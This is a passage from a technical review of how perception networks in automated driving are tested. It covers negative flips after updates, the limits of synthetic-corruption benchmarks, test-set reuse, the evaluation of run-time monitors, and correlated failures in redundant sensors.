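With three seeds the multiplier rises to 4.30, which makes small effects almost impossible to establish. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions over three seeds and reported a gain of 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.8. This result does not establish a gain, but it also does not show that the two versions are equally good, as the paper acknowledges.

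If testers count only which version won, even a unanimous result over four seeds is weak evidence, because four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 12.5% of the time. It takes six seeds to bring that chance below 5%. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which compares small YOLO detectors over four seeds, mentions this limit and also notes that an interval calculated across seeds leaves out the uncertainty from having just 31 test photographs. An interval calculated across the five pairs above would likewise leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test encounters. If all five pairs ran on the same 1,000 encounters, a peculiarity of those encounters would affect every pair, so the developer needs enough drives as well as enough seeds.

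### New mistakes after an update

The 20 new misses in the night example are negative flips, Yan and colleagues' term for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips, here 2%.

A changed model can fail on images that the old one classified correctly, even if its overall error rate is lower. Yan and colleagues examined updates from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to the far more accurate ResNet-152. ResNet-152 misclassified some images that AlexNet had classified correctly, and these made up about 3% of all the images. They also compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their starting values. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Their explanation is that training can end at many different sets of parameters with about the same error rate, and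 each set fails on different images.

Later work has found the same thing in other settings. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) studies updates where the new model has more training data than the old one, as in the night example. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes some flips to small margins. If the correct class scores only slightly higher than the next one, a small change in the network can reverse their order, even where the old network was confident. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that updates to language models cause more negative flips when the gains are smaller. This is worrying for safety work if it also holds for detectors, because late fixes to a mature network tend to bring small gains. Updates can also make a network less robust on individual images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure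 Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these cases robustness negative flips.

These studies concern classifiers and language models, which give one answer per case. A detector can get worse in more ways. It might detect the same pedestrian half a second later than before, or start to produce a ghost detection beside her. Testers who want to count these failures have to define each kind before the trial.

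*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) recommends reporting two ratios alongside accuracy. The first is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, which is 860/880, or 98%, in the night example. The second is the share of the new model's errors that the old one also made, which is 60/80, or 75%. A quarter of the remaining misses are therefore new, despite the high first ratio.

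A new miss puts a pedestrian in as much danger as an old one, so an update that removes 60 misses and introduces 20 is an improvement, and it isn't obvious that a safety case should treat the new misses as worse. However, the developer has studied the old misses and may have designed other measures around them, such as a speed limit on unlit roads, while nobody has studied the new ones. If 15 of the 20 new misses are cyclists, the update may have made night driving safer for pedestrians but more dangerous for cyclists. Testers should therefore look at what the new misses have in common and check any pattern on fresh recordings.

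Developers can also train a network to avoid negative flips. Yan and colleagues add a term to the loss that penalises differences between the new network's output and the old one's:

[α + β·1(old network correct)] × difference between the outputs.

The indicator 1(old network correct) equals one if the old network classified that training image correctly and zero otherwise, so training pushes the new network to imitate the old one's successes more than its mistakes. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks for both the old and new models lowered negative flips further, to 1.70%, but took 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which would be a heavy computing load for a car. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, in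 which developers set a maximum negative flip rate as a constraint on training. A test team could use a similar limit as an acceptance rule, for example by rejecting any update that introduces new misses in more than 1% of encounters, which would rule out the night update.

### Losses outside the target condition

An update meant to improve night driving can worsen the network's performance in daylight or on other classes of object, or cause errors in components that use its output. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) reviews evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task, can make the model less accurate when conditions change. One remedy is to average the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning.

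Showing that nothing got worse takes more data than people expect, so "no significant difference" in a small test is a poor basis for claiming that daytime performance is intact. Suppose the team replays 1,000 daytime encounters and finds 10 misses fixed and 10 new ones. The estimated change is zero, but the 95% interval is about ±0.9 percentage points. If the team had decided beforehand to tolerate a daytime loss of up to 0.5 points, this test could not rule out a larger one. At the same rate of disagreement, narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take about 3,100 encounters.

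Programmers usually save effort by retesting only the parts of a program that a change could affect. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that this assumes changes have local effects, which does not hold in autonomous systems. Whole-vehicle updates have also had side effects. For example, one robotaxi release introduced new school-bus violations.

The problem is greatest where the network does not output boxes. In an end-to-end driving system, the perception network passes a long list of internal numbers to a second network that decides how to drive. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers replace only the first network. The new numbers may contain the same information in a different arrangement, so the car can drive worse even if the new network perceives the scene at least as well.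 The researchers added a small translation layer between the two networks. In their hardest test, a move from real recordings to a simulator, the system kept over 91% of its original driving score after 0.91 hours of adaptation, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining. A loss of up to 9% could still matter for safety. In such a system, a lower miss rate for the perception network is not evidence that the car drives more safely, so the team has to repeat the driving tests.

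### Do gains on artificial images carry over?

Real recordings of bad conditions are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one public set of real fog scenes, Foggy Driving, has just 101 images. Developers therefore often test a mitigation on artificially damaged images.

AugMix is a well-known augmentation method that has been tested in this way as a mitigation (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, *AugMix*, 2019). It makes three copies of each training image and applies one to three random operations, such as rotation, to each copy. It blends the three copies with random weights, then blends the result with the original. It does this twice for each image, and an extra loss term penalises the network if its predictions for the original and the two blends differ.

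The researchers tested the network on 15 artificial corruptions and removed from training every operation that resembled one of them, including changes of brightness and contrast. Otherwise, the network might have memorised the test corruptions, as earlier studies had found networks tend to do. The mean corruption error, which measures a network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, fell from 80.6% to 68.4%. The error fell for all 15 corruptions, and it also fell on clean images, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

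The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The researchers specify 180 passes through the training data for AugMix and one rival method, while the other networks followed a standard scheme, so longer training may explain part of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because AugMix also cut one network's error on corrupted images from 27.5% to 10.9% in experiments on smaller images, where the training length depended on the architecture and not on the augmentation.

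Taori and colleagues asked whether such gains carry over to changes that occur naturally. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Because a more accurate network usually does better everywhere, they first worked out how accurate an ordinary network would be on the changed images, given its accuracy on the standard ones. They call anything beyond that effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − β(accuracy on standard images),

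where β is the trend among ordinary networks. They illustrate the need for this with two networks. One falls from 80% to 75% on the changed images, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the changed images, but only because it started so much higher.

For networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a version of a standard test set with newly collected images. Training on far more varied data was the main exception, but it helped only a little. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on the new images from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

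This is strong evidence that a good corruption score does not prove general robustness. It is weaker evidence about bad weather, because ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, collected in a slightly different way, that are not especially foggy or dark. Some methods did carry over to some other kinds of images. For example, AugMix combined with another augmentation method gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

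For driving scenes, how well artificial corruptions predict performance in real conditions depends on the condition. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* reports a correlation of 0.87 between networks' performance on artificial snow and in real snow. The correlation was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial changes of brightness and real night scenes. The last figure isn't surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter, and a developer who wants to reduce misses at night would learn little from testing with it.

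Most current detectors start from large models pre-trained on huge collections of images. Recent results on whether this pre-training removes the problem are mixed, but they support the older warning. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six such models from OpenAI and Meta and found them generally not robust even to everyday edits such as compression and changes of brightness. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that large pre-trained models do well on controlled datasets but are often less effective on real ones.

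*GIFT* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with gains on both artificial and more natural tests. It adapts a detector built on the pre-trained model DINOv2. The adapted detector's average score over 15 artificial corruptions of street images was 43.5%, compared with 29.3% for a detector that used DINOv2 unchanged. Detection also improved in driving images with fog, rain and darkness. Some of the rain and fog in those images is artificial, however, so the clear-night images are better evidence of improvement under natural conditions.

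*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the test a developer would want. The researchers trained detectors that locate objects in three dimensions on artificial bad weather, then ran them without further changes in real rain, sleet, fog and snow. Their new method beat an earlier one by 2.7 to 3.6 points of average precision, so an advantage gained on artificial weather can carry over to real weather. Both methods trained on artificial weather, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that training helped.

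Natural test sets now also exist for object detectors. One of them, *COCO-O* (2023), measures effective robustness by fitting the trend among classic designs and calculating how far newer ones rise above it. A developer with enough networks to establish a trend can do the same with night miss rates.

Artificial images are probably most useful for choosing what to test under real conditions. Wei and colleagues recorded how 44 classifiers responded to corrupted copies of each image, then checked which images failed when rephotographed from a screen or a print. Retesting the 20% of images ranked riskiest by those responses would have found 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image would have found 58% and 36%. But under the most extreme print conditions, the corruption ranking was barely better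 than chance.

### What repeated use does to a test set

Real night recordings become less useful each time the developer tests on them. Suppose the developer trains ten versions of the network, none better than the old one, and runs them all on the 1,000 night encounters. If any two of them disagree on 60 encounters, as the old network and the control did, their totals will vary by about 5 or 6 misses. The best of the ten will miss about 112 pedestrians on average instead of 120, so the developer would report an improvement of 0.8 percentage points that doesn't exist.

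The effect can be much larger on noisier tests. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting anomalies in graph data, found that reporting the best of three seeds instead of their mean added 2.57 points to the average score.

The problem is milder when developers only choose the best score. If they study the misses and collect similar training images, they can tune the network much more closely to those 1,000 encounters.

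Experience with ImageNet suggests that reusing test images is less harmful than one might fear. Researchers had compared classifiers on the same images for years before others collected ImageNetV2. All 78 ordinary networks in the study by Taori and colleagues scored lower on the new images, but their old scores predicted their new ones almost perfectly, so their ranking largely held. If researchers had mainly been tuning their networks to the old test, the later networks should have gained much less on the new one.

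This gives a developer little reassurance. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images, and the networks came from many separate groups. A set of 1,000 night encounters that one team studies closely after every failure is far easier to overfit. A safety case also depends on the absolute miss rate, and the absolute scores did not hold up.

The simplest remedy is to withhold the reserved recordings from the developers until they have a version they would release, and to give them a separate set for comparing versions and studying failures.

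If the team expects to need several attempts, it can plan for them. If it allows up to five and wants a total chance of at most 5% of passing a network that is over the limit, it can hold the chance for each attempt to 1%. For a limit of 5% misses and a test that permits none, this raises the required number of encounters from 59 to 90. The calculation works only if the test team reports nothing but "pass" or "fail". If it also tells the developers the miss rate or which pedestrians the network missed, they can adapt the next version to the test, and the 1% no longer holds.

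Once the developers have seen the details, the team needs new recordings. These may be easier or harder than the old ones because of the season or the choice of streets, so the team should run both the old and new networks on them instead of comparing the new network's result with a miss rate from last year's recordings.

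## Tests of run-time monitors and redundant sensors

The retrained network in the night example still misses 8% of pedestrians, so it meets the 5% limit only if a run-time monitor catches at least three in eight of those misses. To catch a miss, the monitor only has to flag the network's output as doubtful early enough for the car to slow down or stop, even if it doesn't find the pedestrian.

### What each kind of monitor flags

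The simplest monitors check whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain. These monitors usually compare sensor readings with written limits, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Tesla's cars, for example, have a monitor for poor camera visibility. Such a monitor flags the conditions whether or not the network has made a mistake.

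Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare each new image with the training data. One method measures four properties of each training image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It then flags any new image with a value at the extremes of the training range. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Neither method will flag an ordinary-looking night scene, even if the object detector has missed a man in black standing in it.

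Uncertainty estimates measure disagreement between outputs. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software processes the same image several times, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, usually from different random seeds. If the outputs differ widely, the result is uncertain, but if every run or network detects nobody, the software flags nothing, even if a pedestrian is there. Many methods also assign uncertainty only to detected boxes, so they give no uncertainty for a missed pedestrian. To flag misses, the software has to check for people whom only some of the networks detect.

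Plausibility checks compare successive frames. A pedestrian can't vanish from the middle of the road, so a bounding box that disappears there is suspicious, as is one that suddenly appears in front of the car. These checks can catch flickering detections but not a pedestrian whom the network never detected.

A second network or sensor can detect a pedestrian that the camera network misses. If radar detects an object where the camera network reports an empty road, the monitor flags the disagreement. It raises no flag if both miss the pedestrian.

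### How many of the misses the monitor catches

The share of encounters with neither a detection nor a flag is P(miss) × P(monitor silent, given a miss). If the detector misses 8% of encounters, a monitor that flags 60% of those misses leaves 8% × 0.4 = 3.2%, which meets the target. A monitor that flags only 30% of them leaves 8% × 0.7 = 5.6%, which is above the target.

The second factor has to be estimated from misses by the current version of the network. The 1,000 encounters in the before-and-after trial contain 80 of them. If the monitor flags 48, it catches 60%, but with so few misses the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 70%. Testers can avoid multiplying two uncertain numbers by counting the encounters with neither a detection nor a flag. In this example there are 32 in 1,000. If the encounters are independent, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 4.3%, which supports the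 claim that the target is met. If the developer used these encounters to tune the monitor, the testers need new ones.

The share of misses a monitor catches also means little without its share of false alarms, because a monitor that flagged 60% of all encounters at random would catch about 60% of the misses.

### Scores on unfamiliar images

Researchers often test a monitor for unfamiliar inputs on a mixture of ordinary and unusual images. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen unusual image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

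A perfect score for detecting unfamiliar images doesn't show how many misses the monitor catches. Suppose that only 10 of the 80 missed pedestrians appear in unfamiliar scenes, such as a street full of smoke, and the other 70 appear in ordinary night scenes. A perfect monitor would catch the 10 but leave the 70, or 7% of all encounters, undetected and unflagged. Adding night images to the training data to mitigate the weakness can make this worse, because it makes night scenes familiar.

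Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of test directly in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and changed the brightness of the 10,000 test images to create unfamiliar ones. One monitor used the classifier's internal values to judge whether an image was unfamiliar, and the other used an autoencoder's. The monitor that used the autoencoder was much better at recognising the altered images.

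The researchers then scored the same monitors on whether they flagged the classifier's mistakes. From their figures, the autoencoder monitor flagged 57% of the wrong answers but also 45% of the right ones. The other monitor flagged 23% of each, which is no better than flagging images at random. The classifier got about a fifth of the ordinary test images wrong, whereas testing on unfamiliar images assumes that the network is always right on ordinary images and should never be trusted on altered ones.

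### Hazards removed, hazards left and availability lost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for any monitor. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor. In the simplest version, every case counts equally:

- safety gain = share of all cases in which the network is wrong and the monitor flags it
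- residual hazard = share in which the network is wrong and the monitor is silent
- availability cost = share in which the network is right and the monitor flags it anyway

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. In the night example, with 60% of misses caught, the safety gain is 4.8% and the residual hazard is 3.2%. If the monitor also flags a tenth of the 920 pedestrians the network detects, the availability cost is 9.2%, and about two out of three flags are false alarms.

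The general version replaces these counts with the consequences for the whole vehicle, which can completely change the verdict. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with a YOLOv5 detector and an emergency brake. A monitor flagged images with too little contrast and bounding boxes that appeared suddenly, and any flag stopped the car. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with artificial smoke, sun flare, rain and other disturbances.

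The monitor seemed to perform well on individual frames, flagging about 76% of those with a detection error and about 9% of the others. But the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs without the monitor, and the monitor prevented only half of these accidents while reducing availability by 80%.

Availability fell so far because a single flag stopped the car for the rest of a 220-frame run. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame, 89% of such runs will contain at least one false alarm. A car that slowed down instead of stopping would lose less availability. The accident figure is very uncertain, because 15% of 53 runs is only eight accidents. Preventing four of eight is compatible with a true prevention rate from about 16% to 84%. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which overstates the monitor's benefit.

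A false alarm can itself be dangerous. In another experiment, the monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each site separately, but only about a third when they compared the sites that the drone finally chose with and without the monitor. If the monitor rejects a safe site and there is no other, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road.

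*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, stresses testing a monitor inside the system that uses it, for example by replaying the same scenarios with and without the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a driving monitor made of fuzzy rules, which allow a condition to be partly true.

Dario and colleagues used the measures to compare three monitors for a detector that finds runways during landing. The first checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the permitted approach, the second checked the four image properties described above, and the third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 artificial test images, meaning that it missed the runway, produced a false box or placed its box with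 an overlap below 0.7. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of wrong results flagged | Share of right results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
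| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

The paper emphasises that the monitors complement each other, since together they remove about half of the hazard. But they also reject 40.8% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have reduced the hazard to 12.0%, not much worse than the 10.5% the monitors achieved. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance on its own. That comparison matters less for the monitor of operating conditions, because an aircraft outside the permitted approach shouldn't rely on the detector even when its output is right. The paper concedes that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

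The results of the monitor for unfamiliar inputs varied widely on damaged images. With mild noise it flagged every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images. With moderate frosted blur it did worse than chance, flagging 16% of the wrong results and 22% of the right ones. A developer therefore needs a separate catch rate for each triggering condition, as with the miss rate.

### Moving a threshold to another condition

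Most monitors have a threshold chosen using recorded data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether such a threshold still works when the conditions change. Their detectors find cars in lidar data instead of camera images, so the exact figures don't apply to the night example, but the method does.

Each detector is an ensemble of four networks with the same design, and it outputs a box only if at least three of them contribute to it. The researchers calculated two measures of uncertainty. One rises when the networks disagree about the box's position and size, and the other rises when their confidence that a car is there falls. The software rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above the threshold and passes the rest to the car's path planner.

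The aim is to limit wrong detections, such as a box with no car in it. For each frame, the researchers calculated the share of accepted detections that were wrong, then averaged it over all frames. They fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before seeing any results, along with exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

Each threshold was chosen with a statistical method called Learn then Test. The method takes candidate thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, and tests whether the data show that the average error is within the limit. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last candidate that passed. If the recordings are independent, the probability that the average error at the chosen threshold exceeds the limit is at most 5%, but only in conditions like those of the recordings.

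The researchers then used the threshold, unchanged, in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the error there. There are three possible outcomes:

- The target is applicable if the whole interval is within the limit.
- It is not applicable if the whole interval is above the limit.
- It is not determined if the interval includes values on both sides.

Sometimes no candidate threshold passes even in the original condition, so there is none to transfer. The researchers transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. They used two measures of uncertainty, three limits for choosing a threshold and five random divisions of the data, which gave 240 results.

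When the researchers counted every frame as an independent observation, 168 of the 240 transfers had a definite outcome, either applicable or not applicable. When they counted whole recordings, only 5 did. Neighbouring frames aren't independent, so a safety case should use the second count. All five of those transfers met the loosest limit, 10%. At the 1% limit, testers need at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it, but the validation sets contained 150 recordings from nuScenes and 45 from KITTI.

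The frame counts still show how a threshold can fail. At the 1% limit, transferred thresholds that met the target kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The nuScenes detector had found only about 40% of the labelled cars, partly because the researchers trained it for about half the usual time, so keeping 29% of those would leave about 12% of the cars. A frame where the software accepts nothing also counts as free of errors. A threshold that rejected everything in more than 99% of frames would therefore meet the 1% limit, so a passing result means little unless the researchers also report the share of correct detections kept.

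The table shows four transfers in which the threshold exceeded a limit, with frames counted as independent. Here AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones.

| Threshold moved | AUROC before and after | Share of all detections that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far cars, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far cars, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
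| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the separation score (AUROC) did not fall, but the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. This can happen because AUROC does not depend on how common wrong detections are. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones in any weather. If a third of all detections are wrong, about 8% of the accepted ones will be wrong. If 42% of all detections are wrong, that figure rises to about 11%, although the threshold separates the two groups as well as before. The rest of the increase came from how wrong detections were spread over the frames.

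The rain result is tentative because the transfer exceeded only exploratory limits, never the 1% limit, and because the data came from 24 rainy recordings that also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. Moving the threshold from nuScenes to KITTI gave stronger evidence of the same problem. The separation score rose sharply on KITTI, but the uncertainty values were lower overall, so the old threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

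If a target turns out not to apply in rain, Patel and Jung suggest a separate threshold for rain, a single threshold that passes in both conditions, another measure elsewhere in the system, or a restriction on where the car may drive. A separate threshold requires a rain sensor, whose errors also count towards the limit. If the outcome is undetermined, the developer should record more data and treat the condition as unverified.

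This kind of monitor keeps the car from braking for objects that aren't there. It can't reduce the number of missed pedestrians and may increase it, because the car never acts on a correct detection that the software rejects. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target for missed objects, tested under the same conditions.

### Checking a landing system against geometry

Some monitors compare a network's output with facts known in advance. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built one for aircraft approaching a runway. Their network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate, which is an estimate of the typical size of its error. The runway's dimensions are known, so software can calculate the aircraft position and orientation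 that best fit the four corners.

The monitor then works backwards. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position and compares them with where the network found them:

S = Σ (mismatch in coordinate i / predicted standard deviation of coordinate i)².

The full method also corrects for how the fit reduces the mismatches. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to find faulty signals. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation take up six, which leaves two independent checks. If the network's errors are as large as it predicts, the test statistic S exceeds 9.2 in only about 1 in 100 images, so a larger value is a reason to reject the result.

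The researchers used a public set of runway images, with 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation, and cropped each one to the area around the runway. The version they tested most closely located the runway's corners with an average error of 0.8 pixels. Its predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that correction, a monitor set for one false alarm in 100 images would produce about four.

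In one case, the network had placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. To test the monitor, they introduced the same error into the results for all the validation images and recalculated S. S clearly separated the faulty results from the normal ones, because no aircraft position fits a runway of the wrong length.

This is good evidence that the monitor catches large errors of that kind. It doesn't show how often the monitor would catch the mistakes the network really makes, which may be smaller or affect all four corners. According to the paper, the monitor also works less well when the corner errors are correlated, and not at all when they are perfectly correlated. If the errors shift all the corners to where they would appear from a different aircraft position, the corners fit that wrong position perfectly and S stays small. Missed pedestrians are harder to check in this way,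 since nobody knows in advance where a pedestrian should be.

### When two sensors fail together

A second sensor doesn't require information about where the pedestrian should be. Suppose the developer installs a second camera with its own network, each camera misses 8% of pedestrians at night, and the car brakes whenever either camera detects someone. The combined miss rate is 8% × 8% = 0.64% only if the two cameras' misses are independent.

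This is wrong if the same conditions cause both cameras to fail. Suppose oncoming headlamps dazzle both cameras in 5% of encounters. In glare each camera misses 84% of pedestrians, and otherwise 4%, which still gives 8% overall. Even if the cameras fail independently within each condition,

P(both miss) = 0.05 × 0.84² + 0.95 × 0.04² = 3.7%,

almost six times the tempting figure. Glare causes 96% of these joint misses.

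The same effect can be expressed as a correlation. If ρ is the correlation between the two cameras' misses, and p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two cameras that each miss 8%, this gives:

| Correlation | Both cameras miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.4 | 3.6% |
| 0.6 | 5.1% |

The glare example has a correlation of about 0.41. At 0.6, the second camera would no longer be enough to meet the 5% limit.

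Using different types of sensor should help, because sunlight that blinds a camera leaves radar working. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts this example but lists faults that defeat such redundancy. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system combines it. A calibration fault puts a sensor's measurements in the wrong place while every sensor still appears to work. Neither depends on the weather, so a test programme organised only around triggering conditions would miss both.

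*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports the correlation between the errors of paired simple networks that classify small images. For handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks had the same training data and about 0.58 when they had separate data. For CIFAR10 photographs, the figures were about 0.74 and 0.65. Giving the networks different designs or starting values made hardly any difference. With separate data, each network misread about 10% of the letters, so a correlation of 0.58 means both were wrong on about 6%, compared with 1% if their errors had been independent.

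The researchers also tried to train two networks to make different mistakes by penalising them for sharing errors. A mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong one lowered the correlation between their errors to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, though still not enough to treat the errors as independent. These were small networks tested on easy images, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. The results are a good reason to measure the correlation in a real car, but they don't show how large it is there.

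### How much testing redundancy can save

Developers have a strong incentive to assume independence, because it greatly reduces the data they need. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one example, a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. With this two-out-of-three voting, a miss or a false detection by one sensor alone cannot cause a wrong reaction.

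In the example, testers record 1,000 representative encounters, in which the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The authors estimate each sensor's failure probability by adding one to the misses and two to the encounters, which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors fail:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

If testers treated the car as a black box, they would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as this design requires.

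The calculation assumes that the 1,000 encounters are representative, that the sensors fail independently, and that there are no other uncertainties. The authors justify assuming independence on the grounds that the sensors are of different types. They call this a first analysis and include a separate step for dependent failures in their framework. They also warn that their examples are not fully realistic, so the factor of 100 illustrates the principle and isn't a measured saving for BMW's car.

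The estimate is also sensitive to small correlations between sensor failures. If each pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.01, and all three hardly ever failed together, the estimate would rise to about 6.7 in 100,000. A black-box test would need only about 15,000 encounters to match that, so the reduction in testing would shrink from a factor of 100 to about 15. A shared cause could raise the failure rate further. If one encounter in 10,000 involved a condition that blinded two sensors, the vote would fail at least 10 times in 100,000, and 1,000 test encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including that condition.

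The driver-assistance company Mobileye makes a much larger claim for its own design, in which a camera system and a combined radar and lidar system perceive the surroundings separately. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, this reduces the data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The reasoning is that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours if their failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.01, they would fail together about once in a million hours, or 100 times as often. Berk et al. (2017) had already included dependent errors in a study of combining sensor outputs by voting.

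A developer could try to prove that the correlation is low enough, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The saving in data disappears at very low failure rates, where the developer needs it most.

For a limit of a few percent, testers do not need to assume anything about correlation. They can run both cameras in the same 1,000 night encounters and count how often both miss the pedestrian, which they would expect to happen about 37 times in the glare example. For the much lower rates that a whole vehicle has to meet, they have to look for shared causes one at a time and test both sensors under each. Glare causes 96% of the joint misses in that example, so 300 encounters in glare would reveal more about them than 1,000 ordinary encounters, of which only about 50 would include glare.

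## Records from vehicles in use after a fix

Tests before release cover only the conditions that somebody thought to record or simulate. A car in regular use encounters real rain, dirty lenses and human behaviour that no tester planned for, over far greater distances than a test programme can cover. Field records can therefore reveal a weakness, or a side effect of a fix, that earlier tests missed.

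These records are much less useful for proving that a fix worked. A maker can update its whole fleet within days, leaving no cars on the old version for comparison. Reporting is also incomplete. If the network in the night example misses a pedestrian who is standing safely on the pavement, the car may not record the miss, so the records contain mainly crashes, complaints and police citations.

Outsiders rarely know the exposure either, meaning how often the cars were in a situation where the failure could have occurred. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The fleet grew over the same period, so these counts don't show whether each car became more likely to crash. In 82 of the 186 crashes reported in 2026 by early October, the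 Waymo was standing still, so those crashes probably provide little evidence about what its software can detect.

### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a run-time monitor meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into this monitor in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility.

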